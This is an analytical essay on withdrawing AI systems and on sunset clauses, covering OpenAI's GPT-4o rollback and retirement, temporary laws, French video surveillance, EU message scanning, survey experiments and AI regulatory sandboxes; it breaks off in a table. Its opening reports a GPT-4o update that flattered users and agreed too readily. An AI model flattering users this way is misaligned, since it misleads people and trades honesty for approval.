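In 2025, OpenAI twice reversed a decision about the same model, GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, flatter users and agree with them too readily. By 27 April, complaints had led the company to change the model's standing instructions. The next day, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time.

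The update had passed a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that those users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns and had no specific test for flattery. A trial that measures user preference will not reliably detect excessive flattery, because users may like being flattered.

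On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most users' menus without notice. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described users mourning models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

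Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that people resisted its removal mainly because they had built it into their work or become attached to it as a companion. Lai also concluded that taking away the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are unlikely to be typical users, so the study is better evidence of why people protested than of how many users objected.

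OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5* (Kim, 2026) gives the retirement date as 13 February, 15 days after the announcement. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with some 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, that could mean several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users had lost access the previous August. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

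| | Time in use before withdrawal | Notice | Main replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 4 days | None | Previous version of GPT-4o | Stayed withdrawn |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | About 15 months | None | GPT-5 | Restored to subscribers within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About 21 months | 15 days | Newer GPT-5 models | Stayed retired |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Opus 4.8 | Restored after 19 days with a new filter |

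OpenAI's April rollback and August restoration both returned users to the GPT-4o they knew, although the first withdrew a model and the second brought one back. The rollback came after four days, when few people had adjusted to the flattering update and the old version was ready to replace it. By August, GPT-4o had been available for 15 months, and people had formed habits, working methods and sometimes affection tied to it that a more capable successor did not replace.

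The August restoration may have made the February retirement easier. It gave subscribers six more months to try newer models while they still had the old one, and most of them switched, according to OpenAI's figures. It also left fewer people with access to the old model, because free users never got it back. Either could explain why OpenAI did not reverse its decision the second time.

User demand is a questionable guide to whether OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. Critics had accused the model of flattering people even apart from the April update, and some users may have wanted to keep it partly for that reason. If a developer keeps such a model until users are happy to give it up, the people it affects most may be the last to agree.

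For software developers, losing a model is closer to routine maintenance. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that six models would leave Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep Claude Sonnet 4.6. A month gives a team time to run its tests on the replacement while the old model still works, but it helps much less with users who want an old model's particular manner. OpenAI could satisfy those users by publishing GPT-4o's weights, but then nobody could withdraw the model if its flattery did harm.

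## How often temporary laws expire

Lawmakers who write a sunset clause set the end date before use begins, whereas OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement date after people had been using the model for almost two years. Counts of expired laws don't generally support the usual objection to sunset clauses, which is that lawmakers will keep extending temporary laws until they are effectively permanent. However, two recent permissions for automated surveillance fit that pattern rather well.

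### Temporary laws in Israel's parliament

Bar-Siman-Tov reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, contrary to a common assumption among scholars that "the sun rarely sets on sunset legislation". He also reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of the legislation passed by Israel's first Knesset, or parliament, after 1949 to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015.

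The Knesset may still have renewed temporary laws most of the times they came up. Suppose a parliament renews 80% of the temporary laws that come up, and each comes up every two years. After one decision, 20% of the laws have expired, and after five, 67% have. Someone counting old laws decades later would therefore find most of them gone, even though each vote usually ended in renewal.

Temporary laws also expire for different reasons. A drought-relief scheme that ends when the rain comes has served its purpose, but a programme that ends because its supporters lost a vote has failed, at least politically. Other temporary laws expire because a permanent law with the same content has replaced them. If a law allowing automated triage expired for that reason, a tally would record an expiry even though the tool would still be scoring patients.

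Bar-Siman-Tov thinks his result suggests that temporary laws are useful for ending policies. But in his full article, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), he found that the Knesset's use of temporary laws fell far short of the theory that treats them as experiments to learn from.

### Sunset reviews in the US states

US states have mostly applied sunset laws to government bodies. A licensing board, for example, closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews it and votes to keep it. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982.

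Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* reports the two main counts of boards and agencies terminated under sunset laws. Common Cause, the campaign group that promoted these laws, counted 271 by 1982. A 1990 survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found 325 by January 1989. If the counts are comparable, five-sixths of the terminations came in the first six years. Legislatures seem to have closed the bodies that few people would defend and then been willing to close few others.

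A few states closed most of the agencies. Florida ended 90 and Illinois 50, together over two-fifths of the national total. Florida also created 104 new agencies under the same process.

The 325 terminations would be about 30% of the bodies reviewed if each of the 36 states reviewed 30, but 6% if each reviewed 150. Texas, which people often cite as a success, abolished 44 agencies between 1978 and 2001, or about two a year.

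States found it fairly easy to end the review system itself. Twelve of the 36 states had stopped using it by 1990. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, quotes Kearney's reasons, which include the money and time the reviews took, lobbying by vested interests, and disappointment that so few agencies had closed. Most of the states that gave up had part-time legislators with few staff to carry out the reviews. Even the Texas sunset commission only narrowly won renewal in 1993. By 2002, at least 18 states still had an active sunset law and at least 13 had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs. Another six were hard to classify, mostly because they had switched to another kind of review.

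The number of terminations understates the effect of the reviews, because agencies also changed how they worked. McMurtry argues that even a rarely used threat of closure gave legislators influence. Still, a review of an AI system would need people who can judge whether it works, and many legislatures could not find enough people to judge licensing boards.

### A claim about economic growth

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much bigger claim for state sunset laws in a 2025 paper, which Quandt summarises for the Archbridge Institute. Using about 60 years of data, they compared states that adopted sunset laws with other states, grouping the adopters by when they adopted the laws. On average, adoption was associated with a 27% (roughly $9,000) rise in real GDP per person within ten years. The gains tapered off after about five years.

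An effect that size is hard to believe. It amounts to an extra 2.4% of growth every year for a decade, which would roughly double a typical state's growth rate, yet the states had closed an average of only nine bodies each. Oil may explain part of it, since Louisiana, Alaska, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming all adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1979, around the time oil prices surged, and Alaska's pipeline opened the same year the state adopted its law. Quandt reports that the average effect became "meaningfully smaller" when he and Jones left out states without a good match, and that the estimates for some groups of adopters were smaller or even negative.

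The paper is more useful for separating the expiry of agencies from the expiry of individual rules. Where agencies expire, the gains came in the first rounds of review, which is consistent with the many early terminations in Kearney's figures. Only four states made individual rules expire, and the evidence for those is thin, though Tennessee stands out with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person. Quandt concludes that an expiry date has to be credible, with a real vote and no automatic extension. Quandt and Jones both have a professional interest in the subject, Quandt as chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a policy organisation, and Jones through his work at Vulcan Technologies.

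### France's experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

In May 2023, in preparation for the 2024 Paris Olympics, France authorised software that analyses footage from public cameras and alerts an operator to events such as a fire or an abandoned object. Lawmakers described the scheme as an experiment and set it to expire on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended.

They first tried to extend it through an amendment to a transport security bill. In April 2025, the Constitutional Council ruled that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the technology, noted this ruling in a later case. The original permission had expired by the time of the ruling, but the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics restored it until 2027.

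In summer 2026, before the experiment was due to end in 2027, a public-order law (number 2026-798) extended it to 2030. The article's heading in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) describes both extending and widening the experiment. Until then, police could use the software only at events such as concerts and football matches, for a few weeks at a time. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that they can now also use it around buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

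La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, in which each extension looks too minor to justify a full public debate. Opponents in parliament focused on the software's results. An official evaluation committee had doubted that the software was effective or useful, and Socialist deputies pointed out in an Assemblée nationale amendment that the software had mistaken car headlights for fires and homeless people for abandoned objects. Vicot, Saulignac and other Socialist deputies proposed deleting the extension.

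Supporters answer that the software lets police use far more footage than staff could watch, and that it detects events without identifying anyone biometrically. A bill in the Sénat makes this case. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), its sponsors want to make the technology generally available, and it went to committee in May 2026. Supporters also argue that the first trial was too rushed to be fair. A deputy told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that time had run short before the 2024 Games, and gave this technology as the first example.

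The argument for more time is reasonable, because better software might well learn to tell a headlight from a fire. But if good results justify adoption and poor results justify a longer trial, no result can end the trial. An extension would be easier to defend if it required the police to stop using the software when its error rate exceeded a set limit.

### The EU's permission to scan private messages

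Some messaging and webmail companies voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Their software compares images with a database of known abuse images, or uses AI to detect new images and adults' attempts to groom children. In December 2020, a change in EU law brought these services under strict confidentiality rules. A 2021 regulation exempted the scanning from those rules until 3 August 2024, to give lawmakers time to agree on a permanent law.

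They did not agree in time. *The Council gives the final green light to the prolongation* (Council of the EU, 2024) announced an extension to 3 April 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed another extension, to April 2028.

Three weeks before that proposal, the Commission had published an evaluation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) had to consider whether the scanning balanced the protection of children against users' privacy, and found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer". It saw no sign that the exemption was disproportionate, and noted that authorities had identified thousands of children. The error rates it collected were not comparable:

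- Google reported that human reviewers rejected 0.54% of the items its matching software flagged in 2024.
- Yubo, a social app, reported 13% for software that looks for grooming and new images.
- Meta reported 0.12%, but it counted only the decisions it reversed, so mistakes that nobody appealed are missing.

Many national governments sent their figures late or incomplete, and the Commission's first evaluation, in 2023, had found similar gaps. Lawmakers had much the same gaps in evidence at the second renewal as at the first, although Gersen's case for temporary laws is that lawmakers decide again once they know more.

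Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, objects that national governments are pushing to make the exemption permanent when the Commission's own evaluation could not settle whether it is proportionate. The Commission argues for another temporary renewal because the problem is growing. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026), it says that reports of grooming have risen twelvefold in three years and reports of newly created abuse material more than 200-fold. Those figures are a good reason to want some kind of detection, but they are weaker evidence for scanning everyone's messages, since the number of reports also depends on how hard companies look.

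### A lapse of nearly four months

Most members of the European Parliament were willing to renew on narrower terms. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* records a vote of 458 to 103 on 11 March 2026 for an extension to August 2027 that left out end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. National governments wanted the Commission's longer extension without changes. Talks collapsed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that members rejected the Commission's proposal ten days later, by 311 votes to 228. The permission lapsed after 3 April.

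The scanning continued. The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat had promised to keep scanning, but complained that they had lost legal certainty. The Commission would not say whether they were breaking privacy law. The legal permission had expired on schedule, but stopping the scanning also required someone to enforce the rules that then applied, and no authority was eager to punish companies for looking for child abuse.

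In June, national governments moved to revive the exemption, although Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) warned that this could derail the talks on a permanent law. The revived text reached Parliament at second reading. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, explains that a text at this stage passes unless 360 members, a majority of the whole Parliament, reject it. The text passed on 9 July because only 314 members voted to reject it, while 276 voted against rejection, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. More than 100 members were absent that day, which had the same effect as voting against rejection.

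Slightly more members voted against the scanning in July than in March, yet it lost in March and won in July because the procedure had reversed the default. In March, supporters needed a majority to keep the permission in force, whereas in July opponents needed a larger majority to stop it from being restored.

Parliament did get encrypted messages excluded. France accepted the exclusion with "serious concern" to avoid delaying the law, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that national governments completed the law's adoption on 23 July.

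The new permission ends on 3 April 2028. The text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) requires the Commission to evaluate it within 18 months of its start, or by around the end of January 2028. An evaluation delivered then would leave lawmakers about two months to read it, negotiate and vote. The last evaluation came four months before the deadline, which did not give them enough time.

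| | French video surveillance | EU message scanning |
|---|---|---|
| First end date | 31 March 2025 | 3 August 2024 |
| Extensions and revivals | To 2027, then to 2030 | To April 2026, then to April 2028 |
| Lapse | From April 2025 until the law for the 2030 Games | From April to late July 2026 |
| Evaluation | Committee doubted that it was effective | Data insufficient to judge proportionality |
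| Change in scope | Wider, with fixed sites as well as events | Narrower, without end-to-end encrypted messages |
| Present status | In force until 2030 | In force until 3 April 2028 |

Both permissions expired and were later reinstated. A study that counted expired laws could list each as a success for its sunset clause, while a study that looked only at December 2026 would find two temporary measures still running years after their first end dates. The end dates did have some effect. In Europe, the deadline gave Parliament the leverage to protect encrypted messages, while in France, renewal gave the police more power.

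### Expiry dates for rules that restrict AI

Some people want expiry dates on the rules that restrict AI. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier argues that applying old laws to new technology slows progress, and that end dates would stop misguided rules from becoming too entrenched to change. His example is a US rule that truckers who stop on the road must set out warning triangles, which makes little sense for a driverless truck. A proposal to allow warning lights on the truck instead has not yet been approved. If the rule had an end date, someone would have to update it or let it expire.

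Frazier admits that sunset clauses have often disappointed. Lawmakers can use the promise of a later review to win over opponents and then neglect the review, and companies may not know whether a rule will last long enough to be worth adapting to. He suggests setting the criteria for renewal in advance and asking university researchers to do the evaluations. He also recommends "sunrise clauses", under which a rule takes effect only once the regulator has shown it can enforce the rule.

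Opponents of an expiring safeguard can defeat it just by delaying its renewal. A vendor that dislikes a temporary rule requiring nurses to confirm triage scores only has to keep renewal off the agenda for one session. Lobbying and a shortage of legislative staff helped end sunset reviews in a dozen states, and AI companies can afford plenty of lobbying. The harm from a mistaken expiry also varies. Losing the triangle rule for driverless trucks might do little harm if the trucks carry lights, while losing the nurse's check could hurt patients before the legislature met again.

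Frazier's fallback, a scheduled review without automatic expiry, looks better for safeguards because the rule stays in force if the review runs late. However, he cites nine federal agencies that examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. In a later study of 22 agencies, officials revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of reviews. The difference suggests that a review's usefulness depends largely on how useful the administration running it wants it to be.

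His main argument also applies to permissions, which can become outdated as the technology changes, just as restrictions can. A permission for automated triage should therefore have an end date for the same reason the nurse's check should.

### Which laws get an end date

Lawmakers don't choose at random which laws will be temporary, and this limits what any of these counts can predict. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that the Knesset broadly makes laws temporary either because the problem is temporary or because an end date helps to overcome opposition or avoid scrutiny. Government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. The clause may have won votes, or governments may have attached it to urgent bills that would have passed anyway.

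The overall expiry rate can mislead when applied to an AI system, because it depends on the mix of laws. Suppose a parliament passes 70 temporary laws for passing emergencies and 30 for disputed programmes that people come to rely on. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second expire, then 69 of the 100 laws expire. But a hospital's AI triage tool belongs in the second group. Unlike an emergency drought decree, it would have a vendor, trained staff and a department organised around it by the time its permission came up for renewal.

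The French and EU permissions are more like the triage tool than most of the laws in the Knesset's record are, but they are not a representative sample either. Both involve crimes that politicians don't want to seem soft on, and both became well known because people fought over them. An automated system whose permission lapsed because nobody cared enough to renew it would be much harder to find.

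## Survey experiments on temporary measures

Survey experiments can test whether an end date changes people's minds about a policy. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same proposal. If one group reads that a policy will last six months and another reads that it is permanent, any systematic difference in their answers comes from the end date. Counts of expired laws can't show this effect, because lawmakers choose which laws get an end date.

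*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three survey experiments run online in Israel in 2016, with samples close to representative of the country's Jewish population. Respondents read a proposal to let the Israel Security Agency use physical means of interrogation on Jewish Israeli citizens in terrorism cases. The experiments tested whether an end date makes people more willing to approve a measure, and whether people are more willing to extend it once it exists. Interrogation is very different from hospital triage, but both questions matter for any temporary permission.

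### New policies and existing ones

The first experiment had 1,206 respondents in 20 groups. Each group read that the policy would last six months, one year, three years or permanently. They also read that it was new or had already been in force for six months, one year, two years or five years.

When the policy was new, 65% of respondents approved a six-month version, 61.7% a one-year version, 55% a three-year version and 55% a permanent one. These differences were not statistically significant, but only about 60 people judged each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points.

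Whether the policy was already in force had a clearer effect. Only 59.2% approved a new policy, but 74.8% were willing to extend an existing one. Approval differed little between policies that had been in force for six months (72.8%) and five years (75.8%).

The table gives the main comparisons from all three experiments. The effect size, φ, runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), where 0.1 is conventionally called small and 0.3 medium. The last value is calculated from the published test result.

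| Experiment | Comparison | Approval | Effect size (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,206 people) | New policy, temporary or permanent | 60.2% or 55.0% | Not significant |
| 1 | Policy already in force or new | 74.8% or 59.2% | 0.14 |
| 2 (402 people) | Six months or no stated limit, separate groups | 53.3% or 52.6% | Not significant |
| 2 | Six months, asked first or after the version with no limit | 53.3% or 43.2% | 0.10 |
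| 3 (395 people) | One year, as the shortest or the middle duration offered | 32.5% or 12.6% | 0.24 |

### An end date as a compromise

The compromise effect is people's tendency to favour an option when it lies between two extremes. A temporary policy can look like a compromise only if people also have the permanent version in mind, and most respondents in the first experiment saw only one version. Motsenok and colleagues offered a shorter duration to respondents who had rejected the policy, and 11.3% of them accepted.

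The second experiment tested this more directly. One group considered a six-month version of the policy. The other considered the policy with no stated time limit, and then the six-month version. Of the people in the second group who rejected the unlimited version, 11.2% accepted the temporary one. That was about ten people, or roughly 5% of the group. Motsenok and colleagues point out that a shift of 11% of votes could decide a close contest, but their 11.2% is a share of the opponents, not of the whole group.

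The temporary version also lost supporters. Overall approval in that group fell from 52.6% to 43.2%, which means nearly 30 of the roughly 100 people who had approved the unlimited policy then rejected the six-month one. Some may have thought they were being asked to give up the unlimited policy. In a real vote, most of them would probably choose a six-month policy over no policy.

In the third experiment, respondents saw all the options together and could reject the policy, approve it for one of three limited periods, or approve it permanently. Temporary approval was the most popular choice, at 43.8%, while 38.7% rejected the policy and 17.5% approved it permanently. People seemed to pay more attention to a period's position on the list than to its length. One year attracted 32.5% when it was the shortest period on offer and 12.6% when six months was also available.

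Motsenok and colleagues conclude that offering a temporary version increased overall approval. The third experiment can't establish this, because every respondent was offered one, leaving no comparison group. Over half the people in the second experiment had approved the policy with no time limit, so many who chose a temporary version in the third might otherwise have accepted a permanent one. Anyone who wants decisions to stay reversible would then have a reason to offer an end date.

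### From compromise to renewal

Motsenok and colleagues worry about the two effects combined. Suppose 48 of 100 legislators would approve a permanent law and 52 would reject it. If all the supporters and 11% of the opponents accept a temporary version, it passes with about 54 votes. If being in force then adds 15 votes, it gets 69 at renewal, and a law that would have failed as a permanent measure has become hard to remove.

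They suggest requiring a larger majority for extensions or making lawmakers repeat the whole legislative process. In this example, a 60-vote threshold would not stop the renewal. The example also assumes that the effects can be added together and that legislators respond as survey respondents do. No respondent approved a temporary policy and later faced its renewal, so the slippery slope is inferred from separate groups. That inference also has to be reconciled with the Knesset's record, in which most temporary laws expired.

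### Sunset clauses and political slant

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether a sunset clause makes people more willing to support their political opponents' laws. They recruited 1,639 US adults in 2019 through a website for small paid tasks. Each person read about one liberal, neutral or conservative bill, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. For example, the liberal overdose bill allowed supervised drug-use sites, and the conservative one increased penalties for possession.

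A third of the participants read a bill with no sunset clause. Another third read that the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read a bill with a conditional sunset, under which the law would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

Neither clause raised support overall. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effect was almost zero for the standard clause and 0.06 for the conditional one. Both clauses did raise liberals' support for conservative laws, but not conservatives' support for liberal laws.

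| Average support (out of 7) | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals on conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives on liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals on liberal laws | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives on conservative laws | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because liberals compromise and conservatives do not reciprocate. The evidence that conservatives do not reciprocate is weak, because only about 60 of them read each version of the liberal laws. Calculated from the published averages and standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the standard clause's effect on conservatives runs from about −0.95 to +0.60, which includes the increase of 0.55 found among liberals. Underhill and Ayres acknowledge that the subgroups were too small for firm conclusions and that they did not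 correct for running many tests.

The liberals' average also stayed below 4, the middle of the scale. The end date made them less opposed to conservative laws, but the typical liberal still did not support them.

One explanation Underhill and Ayres explore is that conservatives had less faith in sunset clauses. Among people who read a bill with a sunset clause, conservatives thought Congress more likely to keep the law even if it failed, with an average rating of 3.60 against 2.93 for liberals. Opponents of a law have little reason to compromise over an end date they expect lawmakers to ignore. However, this analysis was done after the fact, and the difference in beliefs could have other causes.

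### How the conditional sunset performed

The conditional sunset did not win significantly more support than the standard one, although Underhill and Ayres expected it to because it ties the law's survival to evidence. Its clearest advantage was among people who already agreed with a conservative law. Their support rose significantly only with the conditional clause. The difference may have been small partly because nearly every bill, whatever its sunset clause, included funding to study whether the law worked. People who read the standard clause could reasonably have assumed that Congress would look at the results.

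A conditional sunset could still be useful when a measure reaches its end date. France extended its video surveillance experiment after an official committee doubted that the software was effective. If the original permission had depended on a finding that the software worked, it would have lapsed unless lawmakers passed a new law to override the condition. The EU's permission to scan messages would have faced the same problem under a similar condition, since the Commission could not tell whether the scanning was proportionate.

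Underhill and Ayres distinguish between clauses that keep a law in force after a successful evaluation and clauses that still require lawmakers to vote to renew it. Under the first kind, a health ministry that certified the triage tool could extend its use indefinitely without a vote. If the ministry had also bought the tool, it would have a reason to evaluate it leniently.

### Why the results differ

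Both teams found that adding an end date to a single proposal did little to increase its overall support. They differ on whether it softens opposition, and their response formats may explain much of the difference. Motsenok and colleagues asked respondents to approve or reject the policy, while Underhill and Ayres used a seven-point scale. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition would still reject the policy, so the Israeli experiments could have missed the kind of softening that Underhill and Ayres found among American liberals.

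The wording differed too. The American bills stated that the law would expire and the old rules would then return, which may have made the end date more vivid than giving only a duration would. The topics may also matter, since some people consider physical force in interrogation wrong even when it is temporary. The country may matter as well, since Israelis are used to lawmakers extending temporary security laws. No experiment has varied these features together, so their separate effects are unknown.

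The survey results differ more from the record of actual bills. Underhill and Ayres cite an analysis by Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 bills in the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, in which 13% of bills with sunset provisions passed, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Legislators may respond to compromise more than the public does, because they bargain over several versions of a bill. But sunset clauses can also help a bill pass without persuading anyone. The 2017 US tax cuts were projected to cost $1.5 trillion with their end dates and $2.2 trillion without them. The lower figure helped the bill qualify for a procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where no Democrat voted for it.

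### Status quo bias and its rival

Motsenok and colleagues attribute the higher approval of existing policies to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser first showed this in experiments in 1988, by describing the same option to some people as the existing arrangement and to others as one choice among several. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with two samples of just over 300 Americans. The bias appeared in choices about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in a choice of car colour.

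Several mechanisms could produce this effect. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so the disadvantages of leaving an arrangement seem larger than the advantages. They may also expect to regret a harmful change more than a harmful failure to change. Some psychologists argue that people simply assume existing things are good, and older things better. *Longer is Better?*, a University of Arkansas account of experiments on this assumption, suggests that it could make even torture seem more legitimate. The Israeli results fit the first part of the assumption better than the second, since arrangements in force for five years gained hardly more approval than those in force for six months.

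The rival explanation is that respondents reasonably inferred that the policy had worked, since officials who want to extend a policy after two years presumably think it has. Motsenok and colleagues gave no information about effectiveness, and they accept that respondents may have reasoned this way. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar argument, that people have probably examined a long-lasting option and found it acceptable. The flat pattern over time counts slightly against this explanation, because lasting five years should be better evidence of success than lasting six months. However, respondents may have based their inference on the proposal to extend the policy, regardless of how long it had lasted.

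To distinguish status quo bias from inference about whether a policy works, researchers could tell some respondents that an evaluation had found no benefit. If approval of the existing policy then fell to the level of approval for a new policy with the same evidence, inference would be the better explanation. If a gap remained, status quo bias would look more likely. Better evaluations at renewal would help people who are drawing inferences, but people with a status quo bias might need a procedure that makes renewal feel like a new decision.

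### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have varied both an AI system's end date and how long it had already been in use. Neither of the two studies appears to have been directly replicated. The 2025 citation of Motsenok and colleagues refers to the same experiments, and the journal later assigned that paper to an issue.

The closest work on AI is about governments becoming dependent on it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read about human officials, some about an AI system with clear benefits, and some about the same system after the government had lost the staff who could replace it. In the tax version of this last description, a return to human checks "would hardly be possible".

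Wuttke and colleagues found that 45.4% of people felt a loss of control with human officials, compared with 81.6% when the government depended on AI. But the description of dependence also mentioned errors that nobody could diagnose and experts warning of danger. They found nearly the same rise when they described AI decisions that were hard to understand or challenge. Much of the reaction could therefore be to bad news about AI in general, and only part of it to irreversibility.

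If status quo bias affects views of AI as it did views of interrogation, people might object to an irreversible AI system before its launch and still vote to keep it afterwards. However, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that acceptance of AI fell as the technology spread. General attitudes to AI may well differ from attitudes to a particular tool that people already use.

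The compromise effect also matters when interpreting polls about AI. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found that most prefer measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. That may be their considered view, but an option can also gain support just because it is in the middle.

An experiment on the triage tool would need to vary at least four things:

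- the end date (none, six months, two years, or two years with a conditional sunset)
- the time already in use (none, six months or five years)
- the evidence (none, good results or poor results, from another hospital so that a new tool can have evidence too)
- the fallback (nurses who can take over, or none)

The experiment should also show some people a single proposal and others several side by side, since the Israeli results depended on this. The four features alone make 72 combinations, so assigning 90 people to each would require 6,480 participants. Researchers could recruit fewer by having each person compare several pairs of systems. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used this method for hiring software, with eight comparisons per person and error rates of 10%, 20% or 30%. Participants would still be imagining the systems, though, and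 opinions can change after a real trial.

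## Evaluations of sandboxes and pilots

A trial lets people judge a system they have used, but it makes withdrawal easier only if a bad result can end the trial. Regulatory sandboxes should make this possible, since each test has a time limit and a supervisor. Researchers have good evidence that sandboxes help firms raise money, but much less evidence on how often sandbox tests lead to anything being stopped.

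### How a sandbox runs

A firm first applies to the authority that runs the sandbox, explaining what its product does, which rule blocks it and how the firm will protect users. If the authority accepts, they agree on limits, such as how many people the firm may serve and for how long. The triage vendor, for example, might get six months to score patients at one desk without a nurse's confirmation, provided it reports every missed emergency within a day. The authority supervises the test, and at the end someone writes an exit report. The product then goes into wider use, continues in a changed form or is withdrawn.

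Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the authority supervising a sandbox writes the exit report, which the provider can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The authority can suspend a test temporarily or permanently if a significant risk cannot be mitigated. The provider remains liable for any damage, but it is exempt from fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

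Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. Tests can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the provider must have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if a test ends early. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. This requirement would be hard for a triage tool to meet fully, because a nurse can override a low score while the patient is still waiting but can't undo the time the patient has already waited.

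*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, confirms that the deadline for each EU country to set up a sandbox has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller firms, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. CMS, another law firm, expects the EU-level sandbox to operate from 2028. Researchers will not have many European exit reports to study for some time.

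Utah and Texas can waive some of their own rules. In Utah, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates an agreement with each company, and the agency that regulates the field must also sign it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, participation carries no property right or licence, so the state should avoid much of the procedure that protects permit holders elsewhere. Texas created its sandbox through the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, and put its Department of Information Resources in charge.

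| | EU AI Act sandbox | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Set in the agreed plan, can be extended | 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause |
| Relief for the firm | No fines under the Act if it follows the plan in good faith | The state relaxes a named rule | The state does not punish breaches of the waived rules |
| Regular reporting | Set in the agreed plan | Monthly | Quarterly |
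| Grounds for ending early | A significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce | Any reason | Grounds such as undue risk to the public |

Utah has the strongest power to stop a test, but it relies more on the company to describe how the test went. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), for an earlier pilot of AI prescription refills, requires the company to write the final report within 30 days of the pilot's end. A company that wants an extension has an incentive to make that report favorable.

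### AI prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only a short list of creams and other topical drugs, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

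In a medical company's pilot of AI-powered prescriptions in Utah, physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's description of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
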